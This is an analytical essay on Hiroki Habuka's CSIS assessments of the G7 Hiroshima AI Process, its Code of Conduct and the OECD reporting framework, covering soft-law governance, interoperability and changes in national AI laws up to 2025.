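# Hiroki Habuka's CSIS assessments of the G7 Hiroshima AI Process and its reporting framework

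## 2023: What Habuka asked of the G7 before the Code of Conduct existed

Hiroki Habuka is a Japanese lawyer and former trade ministry official who writes about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2023 and 2025 he published four reports and a commentary with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research institute in Washington. They cover Japan's AI policy and the Hiroshima AI Process, the Group of Seven (G7) countries' work on common rules for advanced AI.

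At the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), Habuka worked on global digital governance as a deputy director. METI (2021) credited him as lead author of its report on "agile governance", an idea he carried into his CSIS papers. He is now a research professor at Kyoto University's law school, chief executive of Smart Governance and a non-resident fellow at CSIS. He is also one of several representative directors of the AI Governance Association (2025), a Japanese body that had nearly 100 member companies by his count in a CSIS interview, *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025). He had only just become a director then, after the two papers of 2023. According to the World Economic Forum's profile, *Hiroki Habuka*, he also advises the government and consults for leading companies. He knows Japanese policy from having worked on it, but he is also recommending a model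 that he helped to design and that gives companies like those he advises a large part in making the rules.

### The G7, soft law and agile governance

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Commission joins its summits. It cannot pass laws. Its leaders and ministers issue joint statements, which each government may or may not carry out at home. They rely on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for analysis. The OECD is an intergovernmental body in Paris, and all G7 members support its 2019 AI Principles. Its *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, for example, reports the results of a questionnaire put to the G7 governments in the first half of 2023.

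Habuka's argument depends on the difference between soft law, meaning guidance and standards without binding force, and hard law, which carries sanctions. Countries that choose soft law and countries that choose hard law can still aim to make their rules interoperable, so that what a company does to comply in one country counts in another.

Agile governance is METI's approach to governing technology that changes faster than legislation. In the 2021 report, Habuka and his colleagues argued that nobody can set the right rules in advance for systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. They proposed a cycle in which whoever governs a system analyses the conditions and risks, sets goals, designs technical and organisational safeguards, runs them, evaluates the results, and changes any safeguards that miss the goals. The goals may also have to change if circumstances have changed. Companies, experts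 and citizens take part throughout, and the state, which used to make the rules alone, becomes a facilitator.

A later METI report (2022) gives an example. Japanese plants that handle high-pressure gas normally have to shut down once a year for a safety inspection. Since 2017, operators with advanced risk management and real-time sensor data have been able to run for up to eight years without stopping. These operators must still carry out inspections, but they have more say in how they do so.

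The 2021 report kept a role for law and state enforcement, but its main reason for relying on companies was that governments and other outsiders find modern corporate activity too complex to monitor in detail. That complexity also makes it hard to tell whether a company governs itself well. METI proposed to address this through disclosure, outside review and audits, and incentives to cooperate when something goes wrong, so the model depends heavily on how good those measures are.

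G7 leaders called for the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit of 19–21 May 2023, under Japan's presidency. G7 ministers reviewed the initial work on 7 September. On 30 October the leaders issued the Code of Conduct, a list of voluntary actions for developers of advanced AI. On 1 December the ministers agreed on the Comprehensive Framework, which includes the Code.

### February 2023: two groups of countries, three steps

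CSIS published Habuka's first paper, *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation*, on 14 February 2023, three months before the summit. Much of it describes how Japan regulates AI. METI had concluded in 2021 that general binding requirements for AI were unnecessary for the time being, so most companies had guidelines to follow, with legal duties only in particular sectors. For instance, firms that trade securities at high speed by algorithm must register with the government and keep records. Japan was also removing legal obstacles to AI. A 2020 reform let certified lenders set credit limits with data and AI instead of a statutory formula.

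Habuka counts all of this as regulation, including non-binding guidance. This broad use of the word presents Japan as regulating AI differently rather than lightly.

He then sorted the G7 into two groups. France, Germany, Italy and Canada were moving towards comprehensive laws with significant sanctions, the first three through the draft EU AI Act and Canada through its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Japan and the United Kingdom preferred sector-specific rules and guidance. He placed the United States with them for the moment, but thought it might move towards the European model if Congress passed the Algorithmic Accountability Act or a similar law.

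The camps have since shifted, though not in that direction. *AI規制・法令対応情報の収集・分析* (2026), a Japanese overview of AI law from the AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブ, reports that the United States turned towards economic and national security aims in January 2025. It describes a patchwork of state laws there and, by March 2026, the outline of a federal framework. It also records growing resistance to the EU's rules, inside and outside Europe, and efforts to simplify them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

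Habuka's main argument in the 2023 paper was that the two camps wanted much the same things, apart from whether the rules should be binding. Both took goals such as transparency, privacy, fairness, safety and accountability from the OECD AI Principles. Both wanted developers of at least some high-risk systems to inform the people concerned, keep records and carry out impact assessments, which are studies of the harm a system might do. Even the binding drafts left the difficult details open, such as how a company can explain an algorithm accurately in plain language or evaluate a risk that is hard to quantify. Developers would have to work out these details under either kind of regime, and could do so together.

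This is a persuasive case for cooperation on methods, but a weaker case that the two kinds of regime protect people equally well. Habuka lists the common elements without comparing the drafts clause by clause. He also leaves aside legal force, which matters a great deal because the risk of a heavy fine gives a company a reason to do a thorough assessment that a guideline doesn't. He replied that large companies would need good governance anyway, since the market and society would otherwise reject their services. He could point to Japanese AI projects, mostly involving privacy, that companies had dropped under public criticism even though they had not necessarily broken a law.

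Public criticism, however, can only address harms that the public knows about. The 2022 METI report, of which Habuka was also a lead author, gives an example. In 2021, a former Facebook employee disclosed that the company's own research had found Instagram harmful to some teenage girls, and critics said the company had taken no countermeasures. METI concluded that outsiders have trouble noticing such harms and that whistle-blowing channels are therefore important.

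From the resemblance Habuka derived three steps of cooperation, in rising order of difficulty.

Countries could start by sharing incidents and good practice. For example, if a hospital found that its diagnostic software missed a disease in older patients and worked out how to correct the fault, regulators abroad could use the case before the same thing happened in their countries. Habuka wanted rules to be based on such cases because he thought regulation should respond proportionately to concrete needs rather than follow from abstract concepts. His own example of such sharing was the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an international initiative that Japan was then chairing. It was collecting good practice in privacy-enhancing technologies and the use of climate data.

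Common standards could follow where good practice proved general enough. For instance, if laboratories in Germany and Japan used an agreed method to measure an image classifier's error rate, anyone could compare their results. Habuka pointed to work in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and to a December 2022 roadmap in which the EU and the United States agreed to pursue shared terminology, risk management tools and ways of measuring AI risks. He thought standards would clarify what the law required in countries with binding law, and would give courts and the public elsewhere a basis for judging companies.

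The most ambitious step was recognition across borders, so that a certificate or impact assessment required in one country would also be valid in another. For example, a Canadian developer could give the assessment it had prepared under Canadian law to a customer in Japan whose contract required one. Habuka expressly included contractual requirements, which was necessary because a country that relies on guidance may have no official certificate to exchange. He thought it premature to discuss details while the main laws were still drafts, so he left open questions such as who would check the assessors and who would be liable if a recognised certificate was wrong.

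Habuka attached two conditions to the whole programme. Governments would have to involve technical experts, companies and ordinary citizens, and they would have to keep revising whatever they agreed. Both conditions reflect agile governance, and he concluded that Japan's clear vision of it, together with its regulatory reforms, put the country in a promising position to lead the G7.

### What the G7 agreed that spring

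Eleven weeks later the G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki and issued a *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) that has much in common with Habuka's programme. The ministers called for interoperability between national frameworks, backed international technical standards and praised the OECD's work mapping where those frameworks agree and differ. They also acknowledged the need for "agile, more distributed and multi-stakeholder governance". That phrase is unsurprising because Japan chaired the meeting and METI's minister co-hosted it, and it doesn't show that Habuka's paper influenced anyone.

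The action plan that the G7 (2023) ministers attached commits them to raising awareness of standards, helping more people take part in writing them and encouraging their adoption. It mentions certification only as a subject for a workshop or round table, alongside auditing and risk assessment. The ministers did not promise to recognise one another's certificates or to exchange incident reports, though Habuka had thought exchanging reports would be relatively easy.

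### June 2023: the gaps in the Hiroshima texts

Habuka examined the declaration and the leaders' communiqué in a commentary of 6 June 2023, *The Path to Trustworthy AI*. He welcomed the shared values and the goal of interoperability. He also noted that the risks the G7 named were mostly about harmful content and misuse, such as disinformation, online abuse and threats to free expression, and much less about properties of the technology itself, such as the difficulty of predicting or explaining what an AI system does.

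Habuka stressed that the G7 was not trying to make its members' policies uniform. His shortened quotation from the communiqué makes it appear that the "common vision and goal of trustworthy AI" may vary between members. In the copy that Japan's Cabinet Office published in *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), the "approaches and policy instruments" may vary, while the goal stays common. Habuka's own sentence around the quotation explains this correctly.

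The ministers had agreed that AI rules should be "risk-based", but Habuka observed that G7 members already used the term for different things. The EU AI Act sorts systems into four classes, from minimal to unacceptable risk, according to their purpose and who uses them. For example, it classes social scoring by governments as unacceptable, and systems in critical infrastructure that could endanger life and health as high-risk. Users of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assess each system by how probable a harm is and how serious it would be, without a list of preset classes.

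The European scheme would probably class software that helps run an electricity grid as high-risk because it is part of critical infrastructure. An American operator using the NIST method might rate the same software as a modest risk if engineers could switch to manual control within seconds. Habuka suspected that the common meaning of "risk-based" was little more than the old principle that regulation should be necessary and proportionate. If he was right, agreement on the term settled very little and did not bring countries closer to recognising foreign assessments, since two honest assessors could grade the same product differently.

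Habuka was more cautious than the G7 about technical standards. He valued them as a shared basis for audits and risk assessments, but wrote that they are "not a panacea". Standards can specify how to measure a classifier's errors, but people still have to decide how many more errors are tolerable for one group than for another, or what explanation a rejected loan applicant deserves. An early draft of the NIST framework had classed explainability and bias as "socio-technical" matters and treated fairness, accountability and transparency as guiding principles. Habuka argued that such matters call for discussion with the people affected for as long as the system is in use.

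Even a good standard may have no legal effect, and Habuka found that the G7 texts did not explicitly address how standards and regulations fit together. The communiqué supports this finding, since its only commitment on the point is that work on standards will be "respectful of legally binding frameworks". He returned to the problem in the 2025 CSIS interview. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows the European harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the law. In Japan, most standards and guidance are reference material, although following them can sometimes lower the risk of a civil suit. The same work can therefore give a company a legal presumption in Europe but very little in Japan. An international standard does not remove that difference unless governments also change their laws, so this gap seems the most serious of those he identified.

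Overall, Habuka wrote, it was "not entirely clear" what cooperation would add to existing national policies and the work of international organisations. He found two clues elsewhere in the texts. One was a new partnership to put "Data Free Flow with Trust" into practice, a Japanese proposal for moving data across borders with safeguards for privacy and security. The proposal's slow progress was not an encouraging precedent. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe had launched it in 2019, and three international summits had endorsed it without creating a specific framework for cooperation.

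The other clue was a set of proposals from an expert taskforce on governing a digital society, which again promoted agile governance. Besides voluntary action by companies, the taskforce wanted reliable certification, effective enforcement, suitable liability rules and legal remedies, so its version of agile governance includes a fair amount of hard law. The ministers took up the general idea and acknowledged the need for "a possible common approach", but they did not adopt the full set of proposals.

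Habuka mentions the Hiroshima AI Process in only one sentence of the commentary, describing it as a forum for discussing generative AI by the end of the year. The topics the G7 leaders had suggested for it included governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use, but not a code of conduct for developers.

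## 2024: The Code of Conduct and Habuka's proposals for a second version

In May 2024, about half a year after the G7 leaders issued the Code of Conduct, CSIS published Habuka's detailed assessment of it, *Shaping Global AI Governance*. Habuka wrote the paper with David Socol de la Osa, an assistant professor at Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo, and Microsoft funded it. They argued that the Code could help make the G7 countries' AI rules interoperable but was still too vague to guide developers.

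The Code had support outside the G7 by then. On 2 May, Japanese Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which began with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members.

### The Comprehensive Framework and the eleven actions

The Comprehensive Framework that the G7 (2023) ministers endorsed consists of the Code, the OECD's background report on generative AI, the Guiding Principles and a set of joint projects. The Code and the OECD report already existed. The ministers added the projects, which include a competition for ways to counter disinformation, and extended the Guiding Principles from developers to everyone who deploys or uses advanced AI.

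Eleven of the twelve principles match the Code's eleven actions. The twelfth appears only in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*. It asks everyone involved to promote responsible use, for instance by improving digital literacy and sharing information about new risks.

The table summarises the actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, sorted into Habuka and Socol de la Osa's three groups.

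| Group | Action | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management and governance | 1 | Test systems before and after release, partly with outside testers, and reduce the risks they find |
| | 2 | Watch for flaws, incidents and misuse after release, for example by rewarding outsiders who report flaws |
| | 5 | Adopt and publish policies on governance, risk management and privacy |
| | 6 | Protect models and data against intruders and disloyal staff |
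| | 7 | Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, where this is technically feasible |
| | 11 | Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property |
| Stakeholder engagement | 3 | Publish what each important new system can and cannot do, and which uses suit it |
| | 4 | Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, researchers and the public |
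| Ethical and societal considerations | 8 | Give priority to research that reduces risks |
| | 9 | Give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education |
| | 10 | Help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them |

Action 11 shows how general the wording is. In full, it reads: "Implement appropriate data input measures and protections for personal data and intellectual property." A short explanation encourages "appropriate safeguards" for copyrighted content and tells developers to obey the applicable law. Three companies that train models on novels could all say they follow the Code, even if one asks authors for permission, another removes a book if its author objects, and the third only stops its model from reproducing long passages.

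Some other actions are more detailed. Under action 1, the G7 lists risks that developers should test for, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves. Under action 3, it lists what a transparency report should cover, such as the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. But the G7 doesn't define what counts as passing any of these tests, beyond saying that systems should not pose "unreasonable risks".

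### How a voluntary code could gain force

Habuka and Socol de la Osa thought the G7 was the right forum for several reasons. Its members produced about 26 percent of the world's output in 2023, and most companies that develop advanced AI are based there, so interoperable rules among them would spare many developers duplicate compliance work. G7 members also take part in the other main international efforts: the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom launched in 2023, the United Nations' advisory body on AI and the Council of Europe's AI treaty. As democracies, they can build on shared commitments to human rights and the rule of law as well as safety. The drawback is that the G7 leaves out China, which had introduced its own rules for generative AI in August 2023 and had endorsed the Safety Summit's declaration.

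They then explained how a code without legal force could still change what companies do. A company might follow it as a matter of good management, or to prepare for binding rules it expects later. Private contracts could also incorporate the Code. A hospital buying a diagnostic system, for example, could require the supplier to test it as the Code recommends. If the system then injured a patient, a court could look to the Code when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

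These mechanisms are plausible, since courts and contracting parties do use non-binding standards in this way, but there is little evidence that they work for this Code. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025), an updated version of the report, cites general studies of soft law but no contract or judgment that relied on the Code. Its footnote for the claim about contracts and liability leads to the G7 ministers' statement of December 2023, which mentions neither. The Code's vagueness also makes it harder to use in these ways, because a judge who reads that a developer should have taken "appropriate measures" still has to decide which measures were appropriate.

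Governments could also give the Code legal force by referring to it in statutes or copying its content into national rules. Habuka and Socol de la Osa looked for opportunities to do this in five jurisdictions, with the EU covering France, Germany and Italy.

The Code could most directly influence regulation in Canada and the EU because both had chosen binding legislation. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act could have turned the Code's principles into enforceable duties if it came to cover advanced AI. The EU AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved in March 2024, provides for codes of practice that explain how to implement it, and their drafters could refer to the Hiroshima Code or adopt parts of it.

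In February 2024, Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party outlined a law for the developers of powerful models. It would have required seven measures, including outside checks for vulnerabilities and disclosure of a model's specifications. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggested using the Code as a reference for carrying out these measures. Japan eventually passed a different law, which sets only basic principles and a general framework, as Habuka later explained in CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action*.

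The United Kingdom had promised to update its guidance for developers, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, by the end of 2024. In the United States, federal agencies were writing guidance under President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and NIST was preparing a generative AI version of its risk framework. About 80 draft bills also dealt with AI, and more than 30 of those dealt with reducing its risks. Habuka and Socol de la Osa thought the Code could inform all of this work.

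These were opportunities rather than commitments. Only Japan had already put the Hiroshima principles into a national document, its voluntary AI Guidelines for Business.

### Does overlap make rules interoperable?

Habuka and Socol de la Osa based their case for interoperability on a comparison of the Code with one document from each of five jurisdictions. The EU AI Act is the only law among them. The others are Canada's voluntary code for generative AI, Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, the British guidance and the voluntary commitments that American AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. The annex to their 2025 article checks the Code's 11 actions against each document and lists a counterpart in 51 of 55 cases. They found no counterpart for actions 8 and 9 in the Canadian code, action 9 in the British guidance or action 11 in the American commitments. They concluded that the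 national frameworks have "a high degree of interoperability" with the Code's principles.

Some of these matches are loose. For action 4, on sharing information about incidents, the annex pairs the EU's legal duty to report serious incidents with the American companies' promise to "work toward information sharing". It also lists that promise under action 5, on governance policies, and action 10, on technical standards. For action 8, on research into risks, the European counterparts include the AI Act's statement of purpose and its list of banned systems, neither of which requires research.

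Some of the overlap also comes from copying. The American companies had promised to report their systems' "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and action 3 of the Code repeats the phrase. Inflection AI, one of those companies, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the Code builds on the White House commitments. The business guidelines on the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications include a section taken from the Hiroshima principles. According to CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, members of the European Parliament who helped draft the AI Act said the Code had directly inspired some of the Act's sections.

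This copying supports part of Habuka's argument because it shows that governments borrow from G7 texts when writing their own rules. It is weaker evidence that five jurisdictions independently reached the same standards.

The larger difficulty is moving from shared principles to interoperable rules. The overlap suggests that the five jurisdictions have compatible aims, and a developer could probably follow all five documents at once, but one jurisdiction might not accept work done for another. For example, a developer could test a model for bias under the Canadian code and write a careful report. A European regulator might still reject the report because the developer had tested the wrong groups, used another measure of error or relied on its own staff. The developer would then have to repeat the work, even though both jurisdictions agree that developers should test for bias.

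The annex shows where such problems are likely to arise. Its last row lists elements of the national documents that the Code lacks. For the EU, these include assessments that a high-risk system must pass before sale, registration, a summary of training content, and bans. A company would gain most from mutual recognition of costly requirements like the assessments, but the Code does not include them. The documents also cover different systems. The AI Act applies to models that can perform a wide range of tasks, while the British guidance is for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so an ordinary general-purpose model could fall under the AI Act but not the British guidance.

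A better test would have been whether each jurisdiction would accept the same safety report from one developer. Without such a test, the comparison shows that interoperable rules are possible, but not that they exist or would be easy to write. The G7 did not promise them either, and stated in the Code that jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to the actions.

### What a second version should contain

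Habuka and Socol de la Osa wrote that the Code "lacks the material specificity" to guide practice effectively, and they set out proposals for what they called "Hiroshima Code of Conduct 2.0". This criticism also weakens their comparison, since a general principle will match almost any national document on the same subject. A more detailed code would show how far the governments agree, because they would have to choose between their different methods.

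The proposals that build on an existing document are the easiest to act on. The CSIS report recommended a standard format for transparency reports, so that companies could disclose the same information in every country and readers could compare the reports. It suggested the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard as a template, but the British government wrote that standard for public bodies, so the G7 would have to adapt it for companies that develop large models. The OECD's reporting framework later included part of the proposal for a standard format. For risk management and security, Habuka and Socol de la Osa pointed to existing ISO standards and NIST frameworks, and for repeated audits, to British guidance on auditing AI.

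The proposals were also fairly specific about government use of AI. Public bodies should have a legal basis and a legitimate aim for using an advanced system, submit to oversight, and offer redress to people they harm. These limits draw on the Council of Europe's treaty and an OECD declaration on government access to personal data held by companies. They would fill a gap in the Code, most of which concerns developers, with very little on how a police force or welfare office may use the systems.

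The Code's scope is unclear because it covers "the most advanced AI systems" without saying which systems those are. Habuka and Socol de la Osa proposed a glossary and a way to identify advanced systems. Possible criteria were the amount of computation, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output a system handles. They did not choose among these or suggest a threshold, although the choice would determine who has to do what. For example, a test based on computation alone could miss a small model trained on dangerous biological data.

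The report also proposed sorting AI systems into tiers by potential harm, perhaps starting from the AI Act's category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This would move the Code towards the European method, but the report does not explain how countries that prefer case-by-case assessment would come to accept fixed tiers.

Habuka also proposed a list of typical risks, with case studies from the G7's joint projects. His examples include false statements by AI systems, deepfakes, copyright infringement, environmental damage and changes to the job market. The Code already names several grave risks under action 1, along with bias, disinformation and threats to privacy, so the proposal would mostly extend that list to more everyday harms.

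Several other proposals do little more than name a topic. Habuka and Socol de la Osa wanted clear formats for sharing incidents, but they did not say what counts as an incident, who should receive the report or how quickly. This is disappointing because in 2023 Habuka had treated sharing incidents as the easiest form of cooperation. They wanted the Code to list reliable ways of marking AI-generated content, but recommended none. They also proposed certification for high-risk advanced systems, with checks before and after they reach the market. They did not say who would issue the certificates or whether other countries would recognise them, which had been the hardest part of Habuka's earlier programme.

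The proposal to cover deployers and users is similarly brief. A bank that buys a model to screen loan applications, for example, is a deployer. If the model treats some applicants unfairly, the cause may be the developer's training data, the bank's settings or both. Habuka and Socol de la Osa wrote that it was important to examine how to divide responsibility in such cases, but did not propose a rule.

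The boldest proposal concerns redress. A person who claims compensation must normally prove that she suffered damage and that the defendant caused it, but a job applicant who suspects that a screening model rejected her because of her age can rarely see how the model reached its result. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggested that G7 members discuss shifting the burden of proof, which could require the company to show that its model did not cause the harm. They also wanted quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. A voluntary code could encourage companies to offer such procedures, but shifting the burden of proof in court, the strongest protection they proposed for individuals, would take legislation or a change in case law.

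### Microsoft's funding and the later versions

Microsoft had an interest in the subject because it develops and sells AI in all the G7 countries and had signed the White House commitments. Habuka and Socol de la Osa's CSIS report presents differences between national rules mainly as a burden on global businesses, a view that suits such a company. A policy brief from T20 Brasil, a group of research institutes that advised the G20 under Brazil's presidency in 2024, argued that regulatory diversity is not harmful in itself. It warned that harmonised rules could benefit multinational companies while limiting countries' freedom to choose their own approach.

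CSIS disclosed Microsoft's funding at the end of the report. The funding does not prove that Microsoft influenced the conclusions, and some of the proposals, especially certification, audits and a shifted burden of proof, could cost the company money. The 2025 article in the journal *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance* is presented as an updated version of the CSIS report but declares no funding, so readers would not learn of Microsoft's support from its funding statement.

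The article makes few changes of substance. The journal accepted it in October 2024, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa published it on 14 February 2025, a week after the OECD launched the reporting framework. It does not assess the framework. They added the final publication of the AI Act, NIST's completed profile for generative AI and a new count of more than 105 draft bills in the United States. They also became more cautious about soft law. In 2024 they wrote that the Code's direction and weight "wield significant practical influence", but in the article they wrote that such documents "can" do so. They still criticised the Code as too vague and kept nearly all their proposals.

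A third version, *Shaping Global AI Governance* (2025), appeared in August 2025 as a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Generative AI and the Law*. Its summary contains the same main argument and proposals, but it refers to "alignment" between national frameworks and the Code, where the article's abstract had claimed a high degree of interoperability. "Alignment" describes the comparison's findings more accurately. The chapter was less up to date on national law. A *Book Review* (2025) by Andrew Bell, chief justice of New South Wales, quotes a passage in which Habuka and Socol de la Osa still describe Canada as developing a hard-law framework, although its bill had lapsed in January.

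## 2025: The OECD reporting framework and Habuka's case for voluntary governance

The G7 had already begun work on a way to monitor the Code of Conduct when Habuka and Socol de la Osa criticised the Code as too vague in May 2024. Meeting in Verona and Trento that March, G7 ministers promised to develop tools for monitoring how organisations that voluntarily commit to the Code apply it. They wanted to make developers more accountable and to learn whether the Code had any effect. Under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to design the tools. The result was the reporting framework, a questionnaire that companies answer publicly.

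The OECD drafted the reporting framework with experts from business, universities and civil society, then piloted it with 20 organisations from 10 countries, not including France or Italy. The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) dates the pilot from 19 July to 6 September 2024, while the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) gives 9 July as the start. The participants included large technology companies, start-ups, research institutes and firms that sell AI auditing and compliance services.

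Participants liked the draft's broad coverage and its close match with the Code. Their main complaint was repetition, and 14 of the 20 wanted the OECD to merge overlapping questions. Nine asked it to explain terms such as "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". Habuka and Socol de la Osa had already found much the same fault in the Code. Four participants also worried about disclosing confidential information. The G7 kept the pilot answers secret to encourage candour but intended to publish later ones.

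G7 members agreed on the questionnaire and the basic rules at the end of 2024, according to a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and the OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025.

### What companies report and what the OECD checks

The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. Companies answer nearly all of them in their own words.

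| Section | Questions | Example of what a company must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How it tests whether a system is ready to leave development |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it protects unreleased models against theft |
| Transparency reporting | 5 | Whether it gives information about the sources of its training data |
| Governance and incident management | 8 | How it shares information about incidents |
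| Content authentication | 2 | Whether it labels or watermarks AI-generated content |
| Research on safety and societal risks | 4 | What research it pursues to reduce social and environmental risks |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Whether it supports digital literacy programmes |

In its opening question, the OECD asks each company how it defines or classifies "unreasonable" risks, rather than defining them itself. One developer might call a risk unreasonable if its model gives any practical help with building a biological weapon, and another only if the model gives help that is unavailable elsewhere. Readers can at least see the difference, but if both companies report that they have dealt with all unreasonable risks, they are claiming different things.

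An organisation may report if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI or a country that adheres to the OECD's AI Recommendation. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that deployers may take part as well as developers. They also quote a very wide definition of an advanced AI system, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. An ordinary spam filter would qualify. Such a wide definition makes it easy to join, but it doesn't answer Habuka's question about which systems the Code is for.

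Under the OECD's rules, organisations must answer every question, attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. The OECD publishes the reports in full. Its staff check that the organisation is eligible, no answer is missing and the links work, but they do not verify the substance of the answers. The OECD displays reporting organisations' names and logos on its website and states that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code.

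The OECD can remove an organisation that stops reporting, ignores a request for more information or turns out to have acted contrary to its report. But the rules don't assign anyone to look for such contradictions, so the OECD would probably have to learn of them from journalists, researchers or the organisation's own staff.

### What happened to the national laws

Habuka and Socol de la Osa had hoped governments would give the Code force by using it in their own rules. Several of the opportunities they had listed no longer existed by the time the framework opened.

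President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed the same month because the parliamentary session ended before the bill passed.

In Japan, the governing party and the Cabinet Office had both recommended new rules for large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. In its interim report of 4 February 2025, an expert committee under the Cabinet Office instead preferred existing laws for each sector and voluntary action by companies. In *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, published by CSIS that month, Habuka attributed the change to the difficulty of assessing advanced models, the American turn away from regulation and the election of October 2024, in which the governing party lost its majority.

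*Norms in New Technological Domains*, a 2025 CSIS paper by another author, adds that the party made its proposal less to reduce risks in Japan than to avoid criticism for having inadequate laws if advanced AI caused problems somewhere in the world. If so, the party lost much of its motive once other governments became less interested in regulation.

The EU kept its AI Act, although Habuka noted growing concern there that the rules had gone too far. In July 2025 the European Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign and use to show that they comply with the Act. The UK government announced in July 2024 that it would seek legislation on the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill a year later.

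These changes mattered little for the 2024 comparison of texts, which relied mostly on voluntary documents. But they weakened the idea that the Code would gain legal force through national legislation, because the European law was the only one left of the binding laws Habuka had considered.

### Habuka's reply: every country has the same gap to fill

In his CSIS interview of 21 March 2025, Habuka mentioned the repealed order and the refusal of the United States and the United Kingdom to sign the joint statement of the Paris AI summit in February, but he did not believe that these setbacks undermined the broader trend towards harmonisation. He argued that all countries want to speed up AI and none can write rules that keep pace with the technology or the variety of social values, so they all need someone to fill the gap between the rules and what companies are doing.

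In his deliberately simplified account, the United States relies on the market to do this and the EU on rulemaking. Japan lets companies take the initiative and supports them with non-binding guidance. Its government also collects and shares good practice and information about significant risks, which is meant to provide a check on the companies.

On Habuka's account, if no law specified how often a medical chatbot may give wrong advice, an American developer would decide for itself and answer to its customers, and perhaps later to a court. A European developer would look to the AI Act and its standards. A Japanese developer would consult official guidance, which the government would revise as it learned about errors.

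The argument shows that countries share a problem, but not that their policies are converging. Habuka describes three different answers to it, which suggests the opposite. Companies provided better evidence for his optimism. When the framework opened, less than three weeks after Trump repealed the order, the OECD named 13 companies that had pledged to report. Seven were Japanese and six were American, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* argued that no other transparency initiative had comparable support from states and companies, especially American ones.

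Political leaders showed less interest. Shamir and Khullar (2025) reported in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that G7 leaders mostly left the governance of leading AI models out of their discussions in Canada that June.

By October, Habuka saw larger differences between the three models. In a CSIS paper that month, he wrote that the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to achieve technological dominance and export the current administration's values. For example, the plan called for removing references to diversity and climate change from the NIST risk framework. Japan, by contrast, wanted rules that work together across countries with different values.

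He also noted that Japan and the EU enforce their rules differently, which makes this harder. European authorities can act against the provider of a high-risk system for skipping a required process, while Japanese enforcement depends on whether harm has occurred. A company that sold a harmless recruitment tool without the required technical documentation could break European law without breaking any Japanese law. Common reporting would help both governments see what the company had done, but they would still disagree about whether it was wrong.

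### How to collect information from companies

The Japanese model only works if companies tell the government about their problems. Habuka had discussed how to encourage this disclosure in his February paper for CSIS. His advice concerned a new Japanese government body, proposed by the expert committee, that would gather information on AI without legal sanctions. It did not concern the OECD framework, which opened the same month.

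He wrote that the government should in principle request information to find good practice, not to criticise companies. It should handle sensitive material carefully, for example by showing it only to specific recipients. Otherwise, companies that cooperated might face criticism for what they disclosed while those that refused escaped scrutiny, an outcome he called "no good deed goes unpunished". He also wanted the government to replace the committee's closed discussions with an open process involving many kinds of expertise.

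He describes a real problem. If one developer reports that its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in 40 cases, and a competitor reports nothing, the honest company may look more dangerous. The OECD framework is even more exposed to this problem because its reports are voluntary and public.

But his remedy weakens the public pressure on which he had relied in 2023. Information that only a few officials see may help the government write better guidance, but customers can't use it to choose another supplier. Requiring every developer to report serious incidents would also remove the advantage of staying silent, but the system would no longer be voluntary.

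### The AI Promotion Act and the claim of success

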